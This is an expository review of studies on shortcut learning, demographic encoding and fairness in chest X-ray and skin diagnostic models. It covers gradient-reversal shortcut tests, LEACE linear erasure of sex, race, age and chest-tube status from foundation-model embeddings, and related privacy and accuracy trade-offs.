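Fairness between groups changed little. With the vision transformer, the typical AUC gap between men and women narrowed from 0.031 to 0.026, while the gap between patients under and over 60 went from 0.052 to 0.053. The AUC for the age group with the less accurate diagnoses fell from 0.731 to 0.698. Solomon and colleagues also tried balancing the groups in the training data without editing any images. That kept the diagnostic AUC at 0.793, narrowed the age gap to 0.049, and left the gap between men and women at 0.030.

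## X-ray and skin models trained to encode age or race to different degrees

Most debiasing experiments only try to make attributes such as age or race harder to recover from a model. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) also made them easier to recover. They trained hundreds of networks on chest X-rays and skin photographs, varied how much each one encoded about a patient's age or race, and found that unfairness rose and fell with the encoding for some tasks but not others. Even when a probe could predict age equally well from two networks, their unfairness could differ more than twentyfold, so developers can't use the probe's score alone to decide how strongly to debias.

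### Encoding an attribute and using it

A network can encode a patient's age without using it to make a diagnosis. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently and by the same amount. The clinical model scores disease as x₁ + x₂, and age follows x₁ − x₂. A probe can recover age perfectly by computing x₁ − x₂, but the disease score is uncorrelated with age because the sum and difference of two such numbers are uncorrelated. If age followed x₁ + x₂ instead, the disease score would also be an age score, and nobody could separate the two.

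In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) used coloured shapes to argue that a probe on frozen features can't establish whether a clinical model uses an attribute, because training the probe finds new weights that the clinical model may not share.

A model's use of an attribute may be legitimate. Breast cancer is more common in women, and many lung findings are more common in older people. Earlier researchers had mostly studied attributes unrelated to the disease, so they could count any reliance on them as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues needed a definition that also worked for age, so they defined a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. They left it to the user to decide how much improvement is considerable. To detect shortcuts,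 they changed how much a network encoded the attribute and measured how its fairness changed.

### One network with two heads

Each network had a shared feature extractor that turned an image into an embedding. Two smaller networks, called heads, took the embedding as input. One predicted the disease and the other predicted the patient's age.

During training, Brown and colleagues multiplied the age head's gradient by a number g before it reached the extractor, so the extractor moved against

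gradient of the disease error + g × gradient of the age error

When g is positive, the extractor learns features that help predict age. When g is zero, the age head has no influence on the extractor, and the result is an ordinary disease model. A negative g reverses the gradient, so the extractor learns features that make age harder to predict, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on hospital notes.

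Brown and colleagues trained five networks from different random seeds at each of 25 values of g between −0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 125 networks per experiment. They then froze each extractor and trained a new linear probe to predict age. Using probes with one or two hidden layers instead made no material difference.

The first experiments used 65,394 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for training. A network trained only to predict age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, while guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years. For ordinary models trained to detect pleural effusion, the probe's error was 11.9 years, about a quarter of the way from the guessing error to the dedicated network's. These models therefore encoded some information about age, though they weren't trained to predict it.

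Changing g moved the error across nearly the whole range between these two bounds. At the strongest reversal, the new probe did little better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues' adversaries had failed this test. The reversal may have succeeded here partly because the age head and the probe took their input from the same layer.

### Measuring unfairness across ages

Brown and colleagues treated age as a continuous number instead of dividing patients into young and old. They fitted two logistic regressions, one for patients with effusion and one for patients without, that used only age to predict whether the model would flag the patient. Their unfairness score, which they call separation, is the average of the absolute values of the two age coefficients. It is 0 if neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate rises or falls with age.

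Because logistic coefficients describe odds, a score of s corresponds to a change in the odds of e^(10s) − 1 over ten years of age, or 10.5% for a score of 0.01 and 22.1% for 0.02. Brown and colleagues describe this as a change in performance, which makes some of the gaps sound larger than they are. If a model catches 80% of effusions at one age, raising the odds by 22.1% means it catches 83% in patients ten years older. The percentages are closer to the change in the actual rate when the rate is low, as false-alarm rates often are.

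The score can also fail to show that a model does worst for both the youngest and the oldest patients, because the two effects can cancel out. For effusion, Brown and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures, including the largest gap among four age bands, and found the same pattern.

### Three versions of the effusion data

In the original training data, patients with effusion were on average only three years older than those without it. Brown and colleagues made two more versions of the data by leaving out some images. For the biased version, they preferentially dropped older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. For the balanced version, they made the ages of the two groups nearly equal. They did not alter the remaining images, and both versions still had old and young patients with and without the disease.

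They trained the full set of 125 networks again on each version. The AUCs and unfairness scores below are for ordinary models, and the correlations are across the networks trained with different values of g.

| Training data | Mean age with / without effusion | AUC for effusion | Unfairness score | Correlation of age error with unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 55.8 / 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 |
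| Original | 51.3 / 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 |
| Balanced | 50.1 / 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 (not significant) |

A larger age error means the network encoded less about age, so a negative correlation means networks with less age information tended to be fairer. These are rank correlations, so a value of −1 would mean that unfairness fell with every increase in age error.

In the biased data, the ordinary models encoded age more strongly, with a probe error of 9.2 years. Reversing the gradient roughly halved their unfairness and lowered AUC only slightly. In the original data, hiding age made the networks a little fairer but worse at detecting effusion, and encoding age more strongly did not noticeably change their performance. In the balanced data, how strongly the models encoded age had no significant effect on fairness.

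Brown and colleagues tested each model on patients selected in the same way as its training data, so age also helped predict effusion in the biased test set. The AUC of 0.901 therefore doesn't show that the biased data produced the best detector. If ages follow a bell curve with the spread implied by the 13.6-year guessing error, age alone would give an AUC of roughly 0.68 in the biased data and 0.55 in the original. The biased models performed worse on the other two test sets.

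Balancing the data worked better than reversing the gradient. Halving the unfairness from 0.040 leaves it at 0.020, which is still almost twice that of an ordinary model trained on the original data and ten times that of one trained on the balanced data. Balancing also did not lower AUC, but it requires enough patients of every age with and without the disease, which a hospital may not have.

### Why hiding age cost accuracy

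Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, later proved that removal can't be both effective and harmless when the test patients resemble the training patients. They call removal effective if it takes out information that an ordinary model would have encoded, and harmless if it leaves everything useful for predicting the diagnosis. Their proof assumes that a well-trained ordinary model encodes only what helps it predict, so effective removal must take out something helpful.

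This fits the biased data, where age helped predict effusion and hiding it lowered AUC. It explains the balanced data less well, because age was no longer a useful clue there, yet AUC still fell in the networks that encoded the least about it. One explanation is that ageing and effusion affect some of the same features, so removing information about age also damages information about effusion. Another is that reversal is crude, because an extractor can make the age head fail by making its features worse in general. Sharma's matching test favours the second explanation, since direct erasure barely reduced accuracy among matched patients.

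The proof's assumption also fails for the real networks, because they often encode attributes that hardly help with the task, as Kim and colleagues found for sex.

### Equal recovery, unequal unfairness

Brown and colleagues then compared networks that encoded the same amount about age but came from different training data. They took those with a probe error between 8.5 and 9.5 years:

| Training data | Networks | Mean unfairness score | Range | Change over ten years of age |
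|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 24 | 0.0016 | 0.0003–0.0035 | 1.6% |
| Biased | 43 | 0.0384 | 0.0335–0.0461 | 47% |

Even the least fair balanced network scored only about a tenth as high as the fairest biased one, although a probe could recover age about equally well from both. The balanced networks in this comparison probably encoded so much about age only because of the age head. Their disease heads had access to this information, but nothing in the training data made it useful to them.

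A developer who debiased until the probe's error reached nine years would therefore accept both kinds of network, including one whose odds of flagging a patient changed by almost half with each decade of age. For a model trained on balanced data, a stricter target of 13 years would reduce clinical accuracy without measurably improving fairness. The right strength of debiasing depends on how the clinical model uses the attribute, which the probe doesn't measure.

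The probe's score is more useful for comparing networks trained on the same data for the same task. In the biased data, networks with higher age errors were fairer. But this relationship has to be measured for each task, because it can disappear or reverse. Brown and colleagues ran the same experiments for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and for X-rays with any abnormality. With biased data, fairness clearly depended on age encoding for both tasks. With the original data, there was no such dependence for atelectasis, and for abnormal X-rays the networks that encoded age more accurately were fairer. Brown and colleagues suggest that those networks made too little use of age. Removing age from them would probably have made them less fair.

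Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, give a theoretical reason why hiding an attribute can be unfair. If older patients with effusion tend to have more fluid than younger ones, a network can make the two groups' embeddings indistinguishable only by representing an older patient with a lot of fluid in the same way as a younger patient with a little. Both patients would then get the same risk score. Petersen and colleagues argue that hiding demographics is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and suggest that developers who want to prevent shortcuts use methods such as Brown and colleagues'.

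### Race and enlarged hearts

To study race, Brown and colleagues trained networks to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in the CheXpert X-rays. The label appeared on 19.8% of images from Black patients and 11.5% of those from White patients, so a model could gain some accuracy by recognising race. They regarded race as a social category with no biological role in this task, so they considered any use of it likely to be a shortcut.

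The study measured encoding by the AUC of a race probe and unfairness by differences in error rates between the two groups. The correlation between these measures was 0.469. It is positive because a higher AUC means more encoding, whereas a higher error in predicting age means less encoding. Networks that encoded less about race tended to be fairer, and some of them detected cardiomegaly as well as the ordinary models. This was the study's most favourable result for debiasing, since there was no apparent trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

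Age may account for part of it. In the training data, Black patients were about eight years younger on average than White patients, so a network that lost information about race could have lost information about age too. The experiment doesn't separate the two. Glocker and colleagues found that part of the gap between racial groups on this dataset disappeared when they resampled the test patients to correct for differences in age and disease rates. The same correction would show how much of the unfairness in the cardiomegaly models came from these differences among the test patients.

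### Age and acne

The skin experiment used photographs from teledermatology clinics in California and Hawaii, with 12,027 cases for training. The networks classified each case as one of 26 skin conditions or "other". Brown and colleagues analysed acne, the most common condition, because a shortcut based on age seemed likely there. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. A probe on the ordinary models predicted age with an error of 9.6 years, between bounds of 7.3 and 13.3.

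The ordinary models were also very unfair, with scores from 0.058 to 0.076. They were much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. At a score of 0.076, the odds fell by 53% with each decade of age. But changing how much the networks encoded about age did not systematically change fairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.07).

Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was not the main cause. Acne may look different in older patients, or the training data may have included too few older patients with acne. The diagnoses or photographs could also have been less reliable for some groups. Hiding age would not help with any of these problems, though collecting more examples would help with some.

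The evidence against a shortcut is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The correlation of −0.177 has the same sign as the −0.224 for effusion in the original data, which they counted as a shortcut, and is nearly as large. Its p-value is just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, while the p-value for effusion is just below it. The intervention was also less effective on the skin models. Over a wide range of g, their age error stayed close to that of the ordinary models, which left fewer networks with clearly different amounts of encoding to compare.

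A skin model also can't remove all information about age and still diagnose well, because the diagnosis itself is evidence of age. A patient with acne, for example, is more likely to be young. In a simulation, Petersen and colleagues showed that the more diseases a model predicts, the easier it is to guess a patient's group from the correct diagnoses alone, provided the diseases are more common in some groups than in others.

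### Why Brown and colleagues excluded the worst models

For effusion, Brown and colleagues excluded networks with a clinical AUC below 0.8 from the correlations. A model that flags patients at random is useless, but it gets a perfect fairness score because it treats every age equally. Strong gradient reversal can produce models close to this, with high age errors, low AUCs and low unfairness. Including them could suggest a shortcut in data that had none.

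They call the cut-off of 0.8 arbitrary. For atelectasis and abnormal X-rays they used 0.7, because ordinary models were less accurate on those tasks, with AUCs of 0.819 and 0.766 respectively. These limits are generous. An effusion network could lose 21% of the ordinary model's discrimination above chance (an AUC of 0.5) and still count in the test, and an atelectasis network could lose 37%. A hospital that would tolerate a loss of only 5% would need to set a higher limit and check whether the correlation still holds.

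The correlation is also a poor measure of a shortcut's size, because training more networks can make even a faint relationship statistically significant. Brown and colleagues say that their test detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its strength. A developer deciding how strongly to debias a model would also need the fairness and AUC of the individual networks.

They checked the test on handwritten digits, where they could control the shortcut. The networks had to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and each image also contained a small red or green square. When the colour was strongly linked to the answer, the test found a shortcut in all 50 trials. When the link was weak, it found one in three of 50, about as many as expected by chance. They advise checking that the intervention changes how well the attribute can be recovered before interpreting the correlation, because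 random seeds could change the encoding a great deal in these simulations.

### Later tests

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 3,456 networks trained on the MIMIC chest X-rays. They used several training methods, including adversarial removal, and left out models with an AUC below 0.7. They compared how well a probe recovered each attribute with the underdiagnosis gap between groups:

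| Clinical task | Attribute | Correlation of recovery with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are stronger than most of those Brown and colleagues found, but they are consistent with the finding that models can differ greatly in unfairness even when an attribute can be recovered from them equally well. Each correlation is across models trained for the same task on the same data, while those large differences in unfairness appeared between models trained on different datasets. Yang and colleagues also caution that encoding an attribute does not by itself make a model unfair.

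In these tests, ordinary cardiomegaly models had a gap of 20 percentage points in missed diagnoses between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Adversarial training could close this gap with a similar AUC, and models that encoded less demographic information also tended to be fairer at new hospitals. However, AUC does not measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the condition. For the "no finding" label, models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. A doctor reading the risk as a percentage would therefore be misled more for one age group than for another.

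The cardiomegaly experiment is harder to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that removing race barely changed the gap between racial groups. They point out that Brown and colleagues did not compare the size of shortcuts across attributes. When they made that comparison, they ranked race 14th of 24 characteristics by how much removing it lowered AUC. In another test, they removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together. AUC fell by 0.026 on average, but the gaps by sex and age narrowed in only 58 of 120 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance.

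Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies measured the gaps. Suppose a model adds the same amount to every Black patient's score. Their ranking stays the same, so the AUC within that group doesn't change. But with one threshold for everybody, the model flags more Black patients, whether or not they are sick. This shortcut would show up in the error rates Brown and colleagues used, but not in the AUC gaps Kim and colleagues compared before and after removal. Kim and colleagues also edited frozen embeddings with a linear method, whereas Brown and colleagues retrained the whole network, which can change how it detects the disease.

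Training 125 networks takes a lot of computation, and the test doesn't show where in an image the shortcut is. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, developed a method that needs only three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the attribute. They divide each image into regions and rank the regions by their importance to each network. If the tested network's ranking is closer to the attribute predictor's than the balanced network's is, the tested network may be using a shortcut, and the method can map the regions responsible. They used it to look for shortcuts based on sex in effusion and Alzheimer's models, then used the maps to reduce the influence of suspect regions without retraining the models. Like the 2023 test, the method needs patients' recorded attributes and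 provides only correlational evidence that a model uses them.

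## Linear erasure in three chest X-ray foundation models

Brown and colleagues had to retrain hundreds of networks to change how much age information the networks encoded. LEACE edits existing embeddings, and fitting it takes a single calculation. In November 2026, Askari and Golnari used it to remove sex, race and age together from chest X-ray embeddings. Linear probes then recovered the three attributes much less accurately, while average clinical AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. However, a small neural network could still predict sex almost perfectly from one foundation model's edited embeddings. The clinical models still became fairer to younger patients, whose disease they had been missing more often.

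### How LEACE edits an embedding

Sharma's projection subtracts each embedding's component along the line between two group averages. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that such projections usually change embeddings more than necessary. For an attribute with two groups, LEACE moves embeddings along the same line, but by the smallest average amount that makes the group averages equal.

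Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated numbers. The first varies a lot between patients, with a standard deviation of 10, and the second has a standard deviation of 1. Women average 2 higher than men on the first number and 1 higher on the second. One patient is 10 above the overall average on the first number and exactly average on the second. LEACE edits this patient's embedding in four steps:

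1. Subtract the overall average and whiten the result, which means rescaling it so that it varies equally in every direction. Here that only requires dividing the first number by 10. If the numbers were correlated, whitening would also remove the correlation.
2. Find the direction that covaries with sex, which is the difference between the women's and men's averages after whitening.
3. Remove the patient's component along that direction.
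4. Undo the whitening and add the overall average back.

| Stage | Patient, relative to the average | Women's average minus men's |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Whitened | (1, 0) | (0.2, 1) |
| Sex direction removed | (0.96, −0.19) | (0, 0) |
| Whitening undone | (9.6, −0.19) | (0, 0) |

The simpler projection would have changed (10, 0) to (2, −4). Like LEACE, it makes the averages equal, but it removes most of the information in the first number about this patient. LEACE barely changes that number because an average difference of 2 between the sexes is weak evidence of sex when patients differ by 10 regardless of sex.

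With μ for the average embedding, W for the whitening, P for the projection onto the sex direction and W⁺ for the step back, the formula is

edited x = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Erasing an attribute with more categories requires removing more directions, but never more than the number of categories minus one. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT's embeddings, LEACE removed 17 directions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection, the method Agmon and colleagues applied to medical terms, removed 360 and still left some of the information behind.

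### What the guarantee covers

After LEACE, every group has the same average embedding. Belrose and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to no linear predictor of group being able to beat a constant guess, under any convex measure of error. Training a better linear probe therefore can't recover the group.

As He and colleagues warn, the guarantee covers only the patients used to fit LEACE, since group averages among new patients will differ slightly. But unlike Weber and colleagues' orthogonalization, LEACE doesn't need a new patient's sex, race or age.

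Like orthogonalization, linear erasure removes only the differences between the groups' average embeddings, so a nonlinear probe can still find other differences. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without destroying useful information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated.

Belrose and colleagues also tested fairness, using BERT embeddings of short biographies to predict people's professions. LEACE lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement. The same could happen in medicine, where developers would normally train the clinical model after editing the embeddings.

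### The X-rays and the embeddings

Askari and Golnari sampled 15,000 patients from CheXpert, with 44,622 X-rays. They trained clinical models on 10,500 of the patients, used 1,500 to set decision thresholds and tested on the other 3,000. The embeddings came from three foundation models:

- BiomedCLIP learned by matching 15 million scientific images to text.
- DINOv2 learned from general images without labels.
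- RAD-DINO used the DINOv2 approach on radiology images.

Before any erasure, linear probes recovered all three attributes from all three models:

| Model | AUC for sex | AUC for age group | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| DINOv2 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| RAD-DINO | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

DINOv2, which had no medical training, did better than BiomedCLIP on every attribute, so a model doesn't need medical training to pick up a patient's sex. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024), which introduced RAD-DINO, suggests that a model that learns from text may retain less information about a patient's age and sex because chest X-ray reports don't routinely give them.

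Another reason RAD-DINO's scores may be unusually high is that it was probably pretrained on the X-rays in this test. Its pretraining data included 223,648 CheXpert images, according to *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026). Askari and Golnari treat the model's results as an upper bound.

The researchers fitted LEACE to sex, race and four age groups at once. For each attribute, the edit removes one direction fewer than the number of categories, which means one for sex and three for age. In total, it removed only a handful of directions from embeddings with 512 or 768 dimensions. The researchers report its effects for BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO.

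### What the probes could still recover

Askari and Golnari then trained two new probes on each patient's average embedding, a linear probe and a neural network with one hidden layer. The starting scores differ slightly from those in the table above because the probes are different. The percentages are the share of recovery removed.

| Model and attribute | Linear probe | Share removed | Neural network | Share removed |
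|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, sex | 0.893 → 0.564 | 84% | 0.914 → 0.794 | 29% |
| BiomedCLIP, race | 0.704 → 0.512 | 94% | 0.683 → 0.591 | 50% |
| BiomedCLIP, age | 0.746 → 0.442 | over 100% | 0.820 → 0.561 | 81% |
| RAD-DINO, sex | 0.998 → 0.683 | 63% | 0.998 → 0.994 | 1% |
| RAD-DINO, race | 0.802 → 0.541 | 86% | 0.804 → 0.666 | 45% |
| RAD-DINO, age | 0.872 → 0.511 | 97% | 0.853 → 0.692 | 46% |

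For sex on RAD-DINO, the erasure looks fairly effective or useless depending on the probe. Even the neural network's figures may overstate how well the erasure works. On the original embeddings, the network did slightly worse than the linear probe at recovering race from BiomedCLIP and age from RAD-DINO, which a well-trained network should not do. A better-trained network might also recover more after erasure.

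Erasure reduced clinical performance only slightly. Average AUC over the CheXpert labels fell by about 0.02 from 0.73 on BiomedCLIP, and by about 0.01 from 0.77 on RAD-DINO. These are losses of roughly 9% and 4% of clinical discrimination, measured as AUC above the chance level of 0.5. Because the AUC changes are rounded, the RAD-DINO loss could be anywhere from 2% to 6%.

A linear probe still scored 0.683 for sex on RAD-DINO, which is odd because Askari and Golnari had fitted LEACE on all 15,000 patients, including the test patients. LEACE made the averages for men and women equal across X-rays, but the probes used one averaged embedding per patient. Askari and Golnari suggest that this mismatch may be responsible. Suppose one woman has three X-rays with a value of 1 and another has a single X-ray with a value of −3. The women's average is 0 across X-rays but −1 across patients. If all the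 men score 0, a linear probe can again use the difference between the sexes.

Fitting LEACE on the test patients has the opposite effect and probably explains why the age score on BiomedCLIP fell below chance. If a group's average matches everyone else's over the whole sample, any excess in four fifths of the patients must be balanced by a deficit in the remaining fifth. A probe trained on the four fifths therefore learns a pattern that is reversed in the fifth used to test it. New patients would not have this built-in reversal, so the linear scores may overstate how well LEACE would work in a hospital. Askari and Golnari say they used LEACE as an analytical tool, not as something ready to deploy.

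### Which patients the models wrongly called healthy

The fairness test compared underdiagnosis between groups, where underdiagnosis means that the model labelled a sick patient "No Finding". Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, chose this error because a patient wrongly called healthy goes to the back of the queue in triage, while a patient given the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor, who may notice the mistake.

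In their own CheXpert models, underdiagnosis was most common among women and among patients aged 20 to 40. Across their datasets, groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer false alarms. Lower accuracy alone should have raised both kinds of error for those groups, so the pattern suggests that the models labelled patients in some groups healthy too readily.

Askari and Golnari found a similar skew by age. The table gives each group's underdiagnosis rate minus that of the largest group (patients aged 60 to 80 for age, White patients for race). The clinical models here were neural networks with one hidden layer.

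| Group | BiomedCLIP, before → after | RAD-DINO, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 → 0.035 | 0.069 → 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095 → 0.044 | 0.106 → 0.096 |

On BiomedCLIP before erasure, the models misclassified sick patients under 40 as healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than sick patients aged 60 to 80. Erasure cut this gap to 5.4 points, a reduction of 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 15.3). On RAD-DINO, the reduction was 3.5 points (2.7 to 4.2). For Black patients on BiomedCLIP, the interval included zero, so the improvement could be due to chance.

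These intervals come from only three repetitions, each using a new split of the same 15,000 patients. They show that the result doesn't depend on one lucky split, but not that it would hold at another hospital. Askari and Golnari did not repeat the erasure on the NIH X-rays, where the original gaps were small and followed a different pattern.

Erasure worked less well for the oldest patients. Before erasure, the models using BiomedCLIP missed disease 2.7 percentage points less often in patients aged 80 or over than in those aged 60 to 80. Afterward, they missed it 3.5 points more often in the older group. A gap between age groups can also narrow because the models miss more disease in the comparison group, so a hospital would need the miss rate for each age group to know how many more sick young patients the edited models caught.

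### Why fairness improved while sex stayed recoverable

The gaps that narrowed were mostly age gaps, and LEACE removed age much more thoroughly than sex. Clear scans are more common among younger patients, so a model that can detect age gives a 30-year-old a higher "No Finding" score than a 70-year-old with the same faint shadow, and the younger patient is more likely to cross the threshold. LEACE removes much of this difference. The same reasoning explains the results for patients over 80, whose age had made the model more likely to score their scans as abnormal before erasure.

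The difference between the two foundation models fits this account, though two models are too few to establish a rule. LEACE reduced the neural network's recovery of age by 81% on BiomedCLIP and 46% on RAD-DINO. The gap for patients under 40 shrank by 68% on BiomedCLIP and 26% on RAD-DINO.

The underdiagnosis gap between men and women, however, was close to zero both before and after erasure. Removing sex also barely lowered accuracy in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, where sex was only weakly associated with the chest findings. Age was easy to recover and clearly linked to the findings, and removing it lowered AUC by 0.012.

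Those results come from linear removal, so a more flexible clinical model might still use what remains of sex. Kim and colleagues checked this for five attributes by expanding the embeddings into nonlinear combinations and erasing the attributes there. Erasing heart failure or age still affected the clinical models most. Erasing sex or race affected them least, about a fifth as much as erasing heart failure. Diagnostic models therefore probably don't use most of the information about sex that survives LEACE, although anyone with the embedding can still infer a patient's sex from it.

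### Why the gaps on MIMIC did not narrow

Kim and colleagues removed information about age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation from the embeddings of 230,697 MIMIC X-rays, but the AUC gaps by sex and age did not narrow overall. The gap for pleural effusion shrank from 0.018 to 0.006, while the gap for atelectasis grew from 0.031 to 0.038. The test could detect an average improvement of about 0.002, so noise is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

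The two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues left out the "No Finding" label, which the underdiagnosis result depends on. They also compared each group's AUC, which doesn't change if all of that group's scores shift by the same amount. At fixed thresholds, their models had false-alarm gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 by age and race, compared with AUC gaps of 0.05 to 0.07. LEACE could therefore make underdiagnosis more equal without making the model better at telling sick young patients from healthy ones.

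If most of the benefit comes from a shift in scores, separate thresholds for each age group might achieve it without editing the embeddings. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that thresholds for small groups are unreliable, and that their number multiplies when a hospital also wants to account for sex and race. Separate thresholds also require knowing each new patient's attributes, which LEACE does not.

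Kim and colleagues suggest that a hospital decide which attributes to examine first by how strongly each one is associated with the finding among its own patients, rather than by how easily a probe recovers it. The order of importance was almost the same in all six models, including BiomedCLIP and DINOv2. The size of the effect was harder to predict, and estimating each finding's losses from the other nine gave useful results for only six of the ten findings. Most of the X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move, so an outpatient clinic could see a different order.

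### Deleting half of the embedding

LEACE removes directions that involve many of an embedding's numbers. A simpler approach is to delete the individual numbers that reveal most about a patient's demographics. In *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025) tried this on embeddings from BiomedCLIP and Google's CXR Foundation, using X-rays from MIMIC and CheXpert.

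They trained neural networks to predict age, sex, ethnicity and insurance type, and ranked the numbers in the embedding by how strongly each influenced the prediction. Then they deleted the top 10%, 20% or 50% and trained new networks on the rest. Even with half of the numbers deleted, the AUC for sex fell by less than 0.01, and prediction of the other attributes hardly changed. Disease prediction also stayed stable.

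Santos and colleagues conclude that demographic information is spread redundantly across the whole embedding. The stable disease predictions suggest that clinical information is just as redundant, so deleting numbers from the embedding removed almost none of either. This is compatible with the sharp fall in linear recovery after LEACE, since a single direction can combine a little demographic information from every number. Deleting half of the numbers leaves half of that information in place, while LEACE removes the direction and with it the contribution of every number.

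### Blocking neural networks as well

Blocking nonlinear probes is much harder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls it largely an open problem. One approach expands the embeddings into nonlinear combinations of their features and applies a linear eraser to those, but this stops only probes that are linear in those combinations.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, instead train a series of small encoders. Each one reduces the statistical dependence between the embedding and the attribute, including nonlinear dependence, while trying to keep the information the main task needs. This gradual process lets them measure how much task performance falls at each step. Performance fell less for embeddings from more capable language models, where the attribute and task information seem to be more separate.

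They tested the method on text, and the results may not hold for chest X-rays. RAD-DINO would be a demanding test because a neural network could still recover almost all the sex information in its embeddings after LEACE. Hiding sex from such a network may therefore reduce clinical accuracy by much more than the 0.01 that Askari and Golnari measured.

### The training patients stayed identifiable

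Askari and Golnari also tested whether removing demographic information protects privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone with a patient's record tries to determine whether a model was trained on it. Such attacks can work because models tend to fit their training patients slightly too closely. To measure the risk, Askari and Golnari trained 200 clinical models, each on a random half of the patients. For each X-ray, they compared the scores from models trained on that patient with the scores from the other models.

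Erasure made no useful difference to the attack's AUC:

| Clinical model | Attack AUC before | Attack AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| BiomedCLIP, neural network | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.694 | 0.695 |
| RAD-DINO, neural network | 0.907 | 0.913 |

Patients whose demographics were easier to recover were no easier to identify as training patients. In CheXpert, all 72 correlations between the two were close to zero. The patients who were easier to identify tended to have unusual embeddings or many findings. Erasing a few directions for age, race and sex removes little of what makes a patient's scan unusual, so a model can still memorise the rest.

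Training time had a much larger effect. On RAD-DINO, a neural network trained for 30 epochs gave an attack AUC of 0.907 in the main experiment. Stopping after five epochs lowered the attack AUC to 0.694, and the diagnosis AUC stayed at 0.770.

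## Erasing chest-tube status while detecting a collapsed lung

Askari and Golnari lost little accuracy when they used LEACE to remove sex, race and age, none of which comes close to determining a chest finding. In November 2026, He and colleagues used LEACE to remove chest-tube status, which is much more strongly linked to the disease being detected, because a chest tube drains air from around a collapsed lung. Chest-tube status is treatment history rather than a demographic attribute, but the same methods can erase both, and the loss of accuracy depends largely on how strongly the attribute and the disease are linked. Erasing tube status lowered a linear model's AUC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, and a probe could still recover tube status among patients with the same diagnosis.

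### Why chest tubes matter

Chest tubes are the standard treatment for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so a model can score well by detecting the tube instead of the disease. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tested a pneumothorax model on the NIH chest X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a tube and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test had a tube, the overall AUC of 0.87 hid the model's weakness on untreated cases, which are the life-threatening ones.

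Tubes can also create gaps in model accuracy between demographic groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reports that among CheXpert patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a tube. The paper's pneumothorax models had significantly different AUCs for men and women, but the difference was no longer significant when the same share of men and women in the test data had tubes.

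He and colleagues were mainly concerned with privacy. A hospital that receives embeddings for detecting pneumothorax doesn't need to know how other hospitals treated their patients. But it could train a probe on its own patients' records and use it to infer the treatment of everyone else in the shared data.

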